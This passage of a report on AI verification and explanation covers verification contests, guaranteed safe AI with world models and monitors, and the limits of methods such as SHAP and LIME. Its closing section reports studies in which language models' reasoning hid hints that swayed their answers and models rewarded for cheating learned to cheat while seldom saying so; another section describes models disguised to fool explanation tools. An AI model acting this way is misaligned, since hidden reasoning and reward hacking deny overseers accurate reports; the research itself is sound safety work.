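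| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Same class after changes to one, some or all pixels |

VGG16 has 138 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training, but it accounts for only 18 of the competition's problems, and some of those involve changes to a single pixel. Verification is therefore further from modern AI than the size of VGG16 suggests. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The ones in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make them easier to verify.

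*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs for BERT-tiny, a very small language model that the researchers used to classify sentences by sentiment. Their method certified 95–98% of 100 test sentences against small changes to the numbers that represent each sentence. The most capable language models are many thousands of times larger and write whole documents instead of choosing between two labels. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) calls the opacity of language models a fundamental challenge for certification.

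Training a network to be easier to verify may make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One of them classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier could also prove that the answer stays correct if every pixel changes by at most 2 of its 255 brightness levels. Another 6.6% were undecided after 1,000 seconds each, so the true figure is between 66.0% and 72.6%. The same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, classified only 57.2% of ordinary images correctly, and the verifier could certify 35.5%. A regulator who insisted on the stronger guarantee would have to accept many more errors on ordinary images.

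A proof may also not hold for the network in use, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers responded in 2026 by running all counterexamples in a fixed software environment, which makes the contest fair but does not solve the problem for someone who runs the network elsewhere. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, can account for rounding in their proofs.

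### What the specification leaves out

A verifier can prove a property of a neural network only if someone has written that property as a formula over the network's inputs and outputs. Engineers can do this for the rule "If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, do not advise that there is no conflict", because they can define "straight ahead" as a range of angles. A lender can't do it for "Refuse only applicants who would default", because an applicant's file doesn't show whether that person would default.

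Most of the image problems in the competition concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Robustness is useful, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. A network that always answers "harmless mole" is perfectly robust, even though it gives that answer when the mole is harmful. Researchers can link robustness to accuracy in a test by choosing images whose correct class they know, but nobody knows the correct class of a new patient's photograph in advance.

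A lender could still prove some useful things, for example that changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the decision. This would rule out direct use of that field, but not discrimination through other information, such as the applicant's job or shopping habits. The model could also still be wrong about most of the people it refuses.

The sentence classifiers show how a specification can differ from what people wanted. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. The researchers took real questions, produced rewordings of each, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew a box around the versions of each question and used verifiers to try to prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box. If a user phrases the question in an unexpected way, it may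 fall outside all the boxes, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

### Checking answers one at a time

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they have bugs. In the 2026 contest, the fourth-placed verifier, NeuralSAT, gave 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. An aviation regulator would presumably want more than a clean record in one contest before relying on code like this. In the long term, the organisers aim to make verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check.

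Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. In Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, the user states a theorem precisely, and a small trusted program checks that every step of the proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines, so people can inspect all of it even if they can't follow the proof. The proof can come from any source, even an unreliable language model, because the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step.

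In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) advocate proof-carrying code for software in general. Such code comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. A computer could check the proof before running the program, so the computer's owner would not have to trust the AI that wrote the program.

When an answer passes, the formal statement is certain for that answer alone, given the axioms, a correct checker and working hardware. The statement itself most often needs attention. If the Australian government had required a proof for every Robodebt bill, and the specification had defined fortnightly income as annual income divided by 26, the checker would have approved hundreds of thousands of unlawful bills. If the specification had instead required the actual income for each fortnight, as it should have, the system could not have proved a debt from an annual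 total and would have had to request payslips.

Proof checking is attractive where the law prescribes a calculation, as it does for many taxes and benefits. However, the checker will not detect errors in the input, such as a wrong payslip. Where the law uses words such as "reasonable" or "suitable", officials would first have to replace them with criteria a program can evaluate, and most of the disagreement would be about those criteria.

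### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world, not only about its answers. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AI that is more capable than people, since even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. They propose hardware that operates only after checking a proof of safety, such as a DNA synthesiser that would not make a sequence without one. They consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect most systems in use to be ordinary code with proofs attached. Neural networks would help discover the algorithms, which AI would then turn into this code.

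Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteed safe AI, an approach that does not specify what kind of AI the system uses. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

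For a self-driving car, the world model would include the road, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers, and the specification would include rules against causing collisions. Monitors in the car would check whether the world model's assumptions still held and switch to a backup system if they did not. This improves on basic conformal prediction, which gives no warning when its assumption fails. However, a monitor can only check for problems that its designers thought of.

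Writing the specification is already difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on what happens to the person who follows it, so the world model would need to be extremely detailed. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs from an opaque model. They could also use a measurable stand-in for harm, such as user complaints. A capable system might then learn to give harmful advice that nobody complains about.

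### Can anyone trust the world model?

The main objection is that nobody can prove the world model true. A proof that a car will not hit anyone is of little use if the model leaves out children who run after a ball. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe AI of human-level generality was feasible and added that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when our understanding of physics changed.

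Physics is probably the smaller problem. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's theories are accurate enough for the conditions AI systems operate in, and that the specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. They admit that even perfect physics would not settle whether a new molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that researchers must learn by observation.

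The first of their three replies to the broader objection is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe according to the model will be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000 steps, which a robot that acts once a second would take in under three hours. The harder problem is estimating ε, which somebody has to do by comparing the model with the world. That estimate has the usual weaknesses of a test result, and a proof of safety in the real world can't be any more reliable than the estimate.

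Their second reply is that AI dangerous enough to worry about would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be possible only if accurate models of the world were possible too. This is less convincing, because a system needs to understand only one way to cause harm, while a proof of safety has to cover every way. The system's understanding may also be in a form that nobody can read or check. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour instead. But if that range includes drivers who swerve without warning, it may be impossible to prove that a car is safe unless it stays parked away from traffic.

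The third reply is the strongest. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions, but with a world model they are at least written down, so experts can examine them and monitors can watch for violations. A company that relies on road tests also makes assumptions, but it may never state them. This is a good reason to build world models, but it supports a more modest claim than "guaranteed" suggests.

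The verification competition includes small problems of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues describe nine control tasks with two to six variables, in which the network under test includes a description of how the controlled system moves. The verifier has to prove that a system that starts in a safe state stays safe. Another set of problems tests the stability of a controller for a small drone. In these problems, the world model is itself a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion. A successful proof shows that the controller is stable for the approximation, and only flight tests can show how closely the real drone follows it.

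A world model for a drone can at least rely on physical laws that stay the same. To prove its lending decisions safe for its customers, a bank would need a world model of how people lose jobs, fall ill and repay their debts. That would be another model for predicting defaults, with its own errors.

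## Proofs about explanation: when a complex system can be explained faithfully

Nobody can prove today who will repay a loan, but an explanation of a refusal is a claim about a model the bank already has. Explanations should therefore be easier to guarantee than accuracy, and sometimes they are. A bank can guarantee a faithful explanation if its model is simple enough to read, or if it proves that the explanation holds for every file in a range around the applicant's. Without such a proof, several popular explanation methods may reveal very little about a complex model, even if the developer is honest and the software works correctly.

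### What makes an explanation informative

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her score was below the cutoff. This is perfectly faithful to the model, and useless. Günther and colleagues use a similar example to argue that an explanation should also be informative, meaning that it narrows down what the model could be. They define this in four steps:

1. Start with every model the bank might be using, given what the applicant knows. If she knows only that it is a decision tree, this means all decision trees.
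2. Keep the models that would give her the prediction she received.
3. Of these, keep the models that would also give her the explanation she received.
4. The explanation is informative if the models left after step 3 form a less complex class than those left after step 2.

They measure complexity by how well a class of models can fit random answers. Pick n applicants at random, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the model in the class whose scores match the labels best. The average match over many such draws is the Rademacher complexity:

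R(F) = E[max (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)],

where σᵢ is the coin toss for applicant xᵢ, f(xᵢ) is a model's score for her, and the maximum is over all models f in the class F. If scores lie between −1 and 1, a class that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. A class with only one model in it has a complexity of 0, because a fixed model matches coin tosses no better than chance.

After an uninformative explanation, the models that remain possible can fit random labels as well as the original set could. The applicant has learned nothing that limits how the model might treat a sample of other people, or how it might treat her if her circumstances change.

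### Two models with the same explanation

A gradient explanation gives the rate at which the prediction changes with each input, calculated at the applicant's actual values. LIME computes an approximate version. Suppose an applicant earns $50,000, the model predicts a 30% risk of default, and the bank lends at 25% or below. The explanation is that each extra $1,000 of income lowers her predicted risk by one percentage point.

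Let u be the change in her income in thousands of dollars. At least two models fit what the bank has told her:

- Model A: risk = 30 − u
- Model B: risk = 30 + u − sin(2πu)/π

Both models give a risk of 30% when u is zero, and at that point both fall at a rate of one percentage point per thousand dollars. Under model A, a raise of $5,000 gets her the loan. Under model B, her risk falls for roughly the first $170 of the raise, is back at 30% after about $300, and reaches 35% with the full raise, whereas earning $5,000 less would have got her the loan.

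In Model B, predicted risk rises with income along a line with a small ripple, and the gradient at her file reflects the ripple. Gradients at other incomes would not necessarily help. At $51,000 and $52,000 the gradient is again minus one point per thousand dollars, although the predicted risk has risen to 31% and then 32%. She would learn more by asking what the model predicts at those incomes.

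Günther and colleagues proved that gradient explanations are uninformative if she knows only that the model is differentiable, which roughly means that its predictions change without jumps or corners. Adding a tiny ripple at her file to the model that best fits the coin tosses can give it the required gradient. The ripple can be narrow enough to affect none of the sampled applicants, so the model fits as well as before. The same argument works for models that stay close to a straight line, such as model B. Limiting how steep the model can be does not solve the problem either, because a ripple can be small without being steep.

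The explanation becomes informative if the bank also guarantees that the gradient changes slowly. If the gradient changes by at most β for each thousand dollars, her risk after a change of u thousand dollars is within βu²/2 points of what the explanation predicts. With β at 0.02, a raise of $10,000 would bring her risk to 20%, give or take one point. With β at 0.2, her risk after the same raise could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Both explanations meet the definition of informative, but only the first would help her plan. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say how smooth a model has to be for its explanations to be useful, because they measure whether an explanation carries information, not how much.

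The bank could guarantee that the gradient changes slowly just for incomes between $45,000 and $55,000, for example, instead of for the whole model. A gradient explanation with this kind of local guarantee is informative if there is also a general limit on the model's steepness.

### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general, even though it uses much more of the model than a gradient does. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on the model's predictions for files that share at least one exact value with hers, such as an income of $50,123. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put those files in branches so narrow that hardly any real applicants fall into them, and the predictions in these branches can be set to produce whatever SHAP values are required. The rest of the tree can still fit any sample of other applicants.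 The proof assumes that the inputs vary continuously, so it doesn't directly cover files made up of items such as the number of children, whose values many applicants share.

The usual version of SHAP also relies on files that may never occur. Suppose a bank's model uses scores from two credit agencies that always agree, and it predicts a 30% risk for one applicant, compared with an average of 5%. SHAP divides the 25-point difference between the two scores by filling in one agency's score for the applicant and drawing the other from the general population, which creates files in which the agencies disagree. If filling in only the first agency's score raises the average prediction to 25%, and filling in only the second leaves it at 5%, SHAP attributes 22.5 points to the first agency and 2.5 to the second. A developer could reverse these figures by changing the model's predictions for the impossible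 files, without changing any real decision. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative in a formal example of this kind.

An anchor is a rule such as "the model refuses people who earn under $40,000 and have missed two payments", together with its precision, the share of people covered by the rule for whom it holds. An anchor with 100% precision passes Günther and colleagues' test for being informative, whatever the depth of the decision tree. One with 95% precision fails for decision trees in general, because the exceptions could be anywhere. This seems too strict, because someone who learns that the model refuses 95% of people like her has learned something, even if she can't tell who the other 5% are. Günther and colleagues go too far when they write that explanations that fail their test provide no tangible information at all.

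Counterfactual explanations can similarly be weak or strong. A weak counterfactual gives one changed file that the model would approve, but the model might reject an almost identical file. A strong counterfactual gives the file nearest to the applicant's that has a different outcome, so the model would reject every closer file. Strong counterfactuals are informative even for very large classes of models, including all differentiable ones. Practical software usually searches only for some nearby file that the model would approve, so its counterfactuals are weak.

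SHAP, imperfect anchors and weak counterfactuals all become informative if the applicant knows that the model is a decision tree of limited depth, but the applicant may still learn very little if the tree can be deep. A tree of depth K can sort people into up to 2ᴷ groups, and the proof for weak counterfactuals shows a reduction in complexity only for samples of at least 2ᴷ − 1 people. That is 7 people for a tree of depth 3 and more than a million for a tree of depth 20.

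Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) had already published related results in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. As Günther and colleagues summarise them, methods that attribute a prediction to its inputs often fail to show whether a model has a given property. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender's model penalises age would do better to change the age in many applicants' files and compare the predictions.

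Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that the methods they studied could, in their current form, be appropriate under the AI Act, whose Article 86 requires meaningful explanations. Their proofs don't settle that legal question, but they show that the methods don't state how far each explanation holds.

### Are trained models this erratic?

Training on real data does not produce arbitrary functions, so the proofs may be about models that, like B, hardly ever occur. There is some evidence for this. Researchers have built accurate image classifiers whose gradients change slowly, and classifiers trained to withstand small changes often have gradients that people can understand. However, ordinary image classifiers often have noisy gradients, as one would expect from a model with many ripples. Large collections of decision trees, which are popular with lenders, jump from one prediction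 to another and have a gradient of zero almost everywhere else.

Another problem with the objection is that the applicant can't tell whether she is dealing with model A or model B if nobody has established that the bank's model is smooth. The objection is better understood as a reason for developers to find out how smooth their models are.

The altered-input test that Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose is an easy way to check an explanation. If the explanation predicted the model's output to within, say, one point for each of 300 random changes to her file, the bank could be 95% confident that it fails for less than about 1% of such changes. The bank doesn't have to wait to see who repays, because it checks the explanation against the model's output. A computer could therefore run three million checks, and if the explanation passed them all, the 1% would fall to about one in a million.

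The bound would cover only changes drawn in the same way, whereas the applicant will make one particular change. But the test would expose model B almost immediately.

Another objection is that it is unfair to judge a local explanation by what it reveals about the rest of the model, because it only needs to account for one decision. Günther and colleagues reply that these methods all explain a decision by examining how the model behaves elsewhere. A more practical reply is that people use explanations to plan their next application.

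### Explanations that come with a proof

An interpretable model can be explained faithfully without any extra method. If the model is a linear formula, its prediction for one applicant and the weight on each input determine the whole formula, so model B is impossible. In a decision tree of any depth, the conditions on the applicant's path are an anchor with 100% precision, because everyone who meets them gets the same decision.

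This kind of explanation stops being helpful when the bank combines many trees. With 500 trees of depth 10, an applicant's paths contain up to 5,000 conditions, and she may be the only person who meets them all. Even a model that adds up a separate score for each input can be hard to explain from one case. SHAP recovers each input's contribution to this applicant's score, but if the score for income can rise and fall in any pattern, the contribution of her current income doesn't show how a different income would change the result. The bank would have to show her the whole curve. Whether lenders would lose accuracy by using only readable models is a separate question that only measurements can answer.

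The strictest kind of explanation for a model that nobody can read is a sufficient reason, a set of facts in the applicant's file that guarantees the decision whatever the rest of the file contains. A sufficient reason is minimal if every fact in it is needed for that guarantee.

On the US scorecard described earlier, an applicant received 20 points for income, 10 for time in her job and 50 for payment history. Suppose the pass mark is 125 and the maximum scores are 60 for income, 30 for time in the job and 60 for payment history. Her income is a sufficient reason for refusal by itself, because full marks for everything else would bring her total only to 110. Her time in the job and payment history together are also a sufficient reason, because full marks for income would bring her total only to 120, though neither of those two is sufficient alone. The bank could truthfully give her either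 reason, but if it mentioned only income, she might double her salary and still be refused.

A bank can find a minimal sufficient reason for any model if it has a program that can verify the model's behaviour:

1. Hold every fact in the applicant's file fixed.
2. Let one fact vary and ask the verifier whether any combination of values for the varying facts would change the decision.
3. If not, leave that fact free to vary. Otherwise, fix it again.
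4. Repeat this for each of the other facts. The facts still fixed at the end are a minimal sufficient reason.

Explaining a decision about a file with 20 facts takes 20 questions. With a scorecard, the bank can answer each one by simple addition. With a neural network, each question is an NP-complete verification problem. It is probably harder than the problems in the verification competitions, because the free inputs can take any value instead of changing only slightly. A small image with 3,072 inputs would require 3,072 answers, so at 100 seconds each, a single explanation would take about three and a half days. Finding the shortest sufficient reason can be harder still, since 20 facts have about a million possible combinations.

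More computing power would make sufficient reasons practical to compute for more models, but probably not for the largest ones. The result also may not be worth the money. If a network uses every input to some extent, a minimal sufficient reason might list nearly the whole file. It may also be longer than necessary because the verifier checks impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job, unless someone excludes them.

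### How long a complete explanation must be

A sufficient reason explains one decision, whereas *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) considers explanations of a system's entire behaviour. It proves that if the task is complex and the system performs well, the explanation can't be both short and completely faithful. The paper treats shortness as a minimum condition for people to understand an explanation. It defines an explanation as completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone wants.

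For a prompt x with the correct answer y, the main inequality (in bits) is

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L + 2 log₂(L + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

Q(y|x) is the probability that the system gives the correct answer, so the first term, the log perplexity, is small when the system performs well. L is the length of the explanation. C(y|x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the answer when given the prompt. The constant c does not depend on the AI system. To cover a whole task, Suzuki and Wang average both sides over its prompts and answers.

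The proof uses an idea from data compression. Suppose you want to send the answer to someone who already has the prompt and the explanation. She can calculate the probability of every possible answer and assign each one a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to its probability. You only have to send enough binary digits to identify the right segment. An answer with a probability of 1/8 takes about three digits and perhaps a few more. The explanation and the digits together work as a program for printing the answer, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. If that program has 1,000 bits and the digits take up 200, the explanation must supply roughly the other 800.

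Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers of text and image generators must give up complete faithfulness, but they don't calculate the bound for any real task. A rough estimate suggests that the bound is often weak. A program can print any answer by containing a copy of it, so the complexity for one prompt can't be much greater than the length of the answer. A page of English has about 3,000 characters, which compress to roughly 3,000 bits. If the system had to produce exactly that page every time, a complete explanation of its response could be "it always prints the following", with the page attached. If many different pages would be acceptable, a good language model would also need about 3,000 bits to identify the one that somebody actually wrote, so the log perplexity would satisfy the inequality without any explanation.

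An uncompressed image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values per pixel takes up about 6.3 million bits. A text of that size would take about 14 hours to read at 238 words a minute, the speed Suzuki and Wang cite. That is too long for an explanation, but most of those bits describe details the prompt leaves open, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. The log perplexity also includes these details. A loan decision is either "approve" or "refuse", which takes one bit, so the bound has no practical effect there.

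The bound matters more when a prompt has one correct answer that is long and has no pattern. Suzuki and Wang's example of a large gap between complexity and ordinary unpredictability is a system that must always output the same string of this kind. A more realistic example is a model that can correctly recite a million people's birthdays. Each birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so a complete explanation of the model would need at least 8.5 million bits to include them all, but an explanation of why the model refused someone a loan could leave them out.

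Suzuki and Wang also point out that even a small language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits, while a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits a year. The parameters are a complete explanation of the model, but reading them would take about 14 years. These figures do not rule out a much shorter explanation. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the claim that no short program could perform as well as a large language model is only a hypothesis, though the long failure of simpler programs to write good text makes it plausible.

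The paper is a preprint, and its result applies only to complete faithfulness. The result does not limit explanations that are faithful about the behaviour somebody cares about, and Suzuki and Wang recommend that researchers aim for those. They leave open what limits apply to almost completely faithful explanations.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

An explanation can be complete and faithful to the model and still not reveal why people default, fall ill or leave their jobs. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe this as a problem of identification. Suppose o stands for everything an institution has recorded, including outcomes, and z for a hidden cause. Any account of the hidden cause has the form

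p(o, z) = p(o) q(z|o),

where p(o) is how often each record occurs and q(z|o) is how likely each cause is, given the record. The data determine p(o), but without further assumptions they do not restrict q(z|o) at all. Infinitely many accounts therefore fit the same records equally well.

In the loan example, 300 of the 500 applicants with weak records default. Perhaps most of those who default lose their jobs, or perhaps most of them spend carelessly. A model can predict the defaults equally well whichever is true. But if the cause is job loss, the bank might make these loans safer by letting people postpone payments while they look for work. Records of another million borrowers would not show which explanation is true if they contained the same kinds of information, but employment records might. Spending more money can therefore help the bank find the cause, but only if it goes toward a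 different kind of evidence.

Interpretable models have this problem too. Mukundan and colleagues consider a university that predicts students' grades from their test scores and treats the prediction as a measure of their potential. Suppose one more point on the test adds 0.5 to a student's grade, one more point of school quality adds 0.4, and students who score a point higher come from schools that are half a point better on average. A model that uses only test scores will give the scores a weight of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Anyone can read that weight, and it is exactly what the model uses. But 0.2 of it comes from school quality, so a university that attributes the whole weight to potential will underestimate students from bad schools.

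Some hidden causes matter less than others. Mukundan and colleagues point out that the number of recorded cases in an epidemic depends on both the number of infections and the share that doctors detect. A thousand recorded cases could mean 10,000 infections of which doctors detect a tenth, or 2,000 of which they detect half. If hospitals can cope with 10,000 infections, the government doesn't need to know which is true before deciding against extra beds. If they can cope with only 5,000, the government does need to know, and would have to test a random sample of the population to find out.

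In other cases, there is good reason to think the data directly show what the model is meant to detect. The eye disease diabetic retinopathy visibly changes the retina, so a photograph of the retina is direct evidence of it. Nothing in a person's employment history shows diligence as directly. If a hiring model accurately predicts that an applicant will leave within a year, the reason could be that she is lazy or that people like her tend to get the worst managers. Mukundan and colleagues would require the employer to justify its decision by the prediction alone, unless the employer has separate evidence about her character.

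## Controlled tests of explanation methods

Nobody can look up the true reason for a complex model's decision and compare it with the explanation, so experimenters create cases in which they know part of the answer. They destroy what a network has learned and check whether the explanation changes. They also build models that use only one fact about each person and check whether the explanation identifies that fact. With language models, they add a hint to a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Many explanations have failed such tests, including some from very popular methods.

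### Maps from scrambled networks

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. If a network correctly identifies a bird and the map highlights the bird, the map looks convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all.

In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the map again after each step. Randomising all the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that still highlights the bird afterwards can't be based on that learning. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network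 trained on the correct labels.

Simple gradient maps changed as they should, as did maps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights larger regions. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, even when every weight in the network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that traces outlines without using any model. People probably find such maps persuasive because they would look at the bird's outline themselves.

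For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The integrated gradients map, for example, still showed the bird after randomisation, but whether each pixel counted for or against the answer was no longer related to the original map. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as fully passing.

Even a program that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass the test, because new weights would produce new noise. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Some developers now apply it to their own work. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the weights of its image classifier changed the classifier's maps a great deal.

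### A biased rule that LIME and SHAP missed

Regulators might hope to find discrimination by reading a model's explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) tested this with models whose decisions depended entirely on race or sex, using data on criminal defendants, American communities and German borrowers. The models were disguised to see whether LIME and SHAP explanations would still show the real reason for the decisions.

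LIME usually did not rank race or sex as the most important factor. It ranked an irrelevant factor first for every test case in two of the datasets and for 91% of cases in the German credit data. The disguise was less effective against SHAP, but it still removed race or sex from first place in 67% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the version of the disguise.

Slack and colleagues set out to deceive, so their results don't show how often an ordinary lender's explanations hide discrimination. The models disguised to fool SHAP also made the same prediction as the openly biased ones in only 75% to 91% of cases. But the experiment shows that innocent-looking explanations can't establish that a model is fair if its developer wants to hide discrimination. Comparing outcomes between groups, as Krishnan suggests, would still expose the disguised models, because they kept discriminating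 against real people.

The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026) still lists this result among the known weaknesses of explanation methods. It also describes attacks on images, in which a change too small for people to notice can completely alter a gradient-based explanation of a network's prediction while leaving the prediction almost the same.

### When methods disagree

A bank that distrusts one explanation method might use several and check whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had found that the methods disagreed.

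Krishna and colleagues measured how much explanation methods disagree by applying six of them to models trained on four datasets. They compared how many of the most important factors two methods had in common, whether the methods ranked these factors in the same order, and whether they agreed on which factors raised or lowered the model's output. The disagreement was worst for news articles, where each word is a factor. When two methods each listed the 11 most important words, usually fewer than 10% of the words were in the same position on both lists.

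The methods' top-five lists agreed more for criminal defendants, but the model used only seven facts about each defendant, so any two lists had to share at least three. In the full rankings, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods put the facts in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches, whereas two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001, which is practically no relationship.

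Disagreement does not prove that either explanation is wrong. Suppose a bank calculates the risk of default, in percentage points, as

20 − 0.2 × income in thousands + 5 × missed payments.

An applicant earns $50,000 and has never missed a payment. A gradient explanation ranks missed payments first, because one missed payment would add 5 points to her score, while another $1,000 of income would take off only 0.2. A method that multiplies each gradient by her actual value ranks income first, because her income takes 10 points off her score and missed payments add none. Both explanations are faithful to the formula, but the first measures how much her score would change if an input changed, and the second measures how much each input contributes to her current score. If the bank's letter lists only "main factors", she can't tell which method it used.

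Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. About a third of the answers cited a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third cited how well the explanation matched intuition. Intuition is a poor guide because an explanation is most valuable when it reveals something unexpected. A doctor who trusted intuition would have rejected an accurate explanation showing that the pneumonia model rated asthmatic patients as lower risk.

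Fourteen of the participants had faced such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's figure of 86% with no principled method therefore represents 12 of 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would reduce confusion for data scientists, but LIME and SHAP could agree and still both fail to show that a model bases its decisions on race.

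### Repairs since 2025

Researchers have since developed explanations that come with some assurance, usually about a narrower property than faithfulness. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) offers a check that works with any method that lists important factors. The checker gives the model only the listed factors, then repeatedly adds a few of the others at random and counts how often the prediction stays the same. By a standard statistical bound, 150 random trials are enough to put the estimate within 10 percentage points of the true share with 90% confidence. If the prediction hardly ever changes, the listed factors are enough to determine the prediction in nearly all such cases. This probabilistic guarantee is weaker than a sufficient reason but takes far less computation.

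*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) uses conformal prediction for a similar purpose. The user chooses a confidence level, and the method finds parts of an image that are enough to reproduce the model's prediction at that level. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) gives explanations with certified resistance to manipulation for models that combine many predictions made from random parts of the input. In a test on film reviews that an attacker had altered, deleting the 10% of words the method rated most important changed the model's answer for 98% of the reviews. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the kind of disguise Slack and colleagues used.

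These methods repair particular faults, and a lender can't simply apply them all to its existing model, because some work only on images or on one type of model. Stability alone is not very useful, since a map that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable, whatever the model had based its decision on. According to *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), tools for certifying predictions are mature, whereas certification of explanations "barely exists".

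### Planted hints

Researchers can also test whether a language model's written reasoning leaves something out. Suppose a bank asks a model about a loan application and the model recommends approval. The bank then resubmits the file with the added line "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one." If the model now recommends refusal, the added line probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Researchers add hints like this to many questions and, among the answers that change to the hinted option, measure how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If 200 answers change and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 80 of them, the rate is 40%.

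Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased the prompts they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, either by arranging the worked examples so that the correct answer was always option A or by having the user suggest an answer. Both models became less accurate when the bias pointed to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell most, by 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks, when the user suggested wrong answers to GPT-3.5. The models' explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

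Those models had no special training in reasoning at length. In 2025, Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models that did, DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Some later papers put the rate below 20%, which was true of many individual kinds of hint but not of the averages. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that rewarding correct answers during training raised these rates at first, but that they soon levelled off. Anthropic also trained models in settings where they could earn rewards by cheating. The models learned to cheat, but they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

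*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the largest replication so far, found much higher rates of acknowledgment. It tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and did not rise consistently with model size.

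DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young gives three likely reasons: the hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage unless they know the exact hints and judge used.

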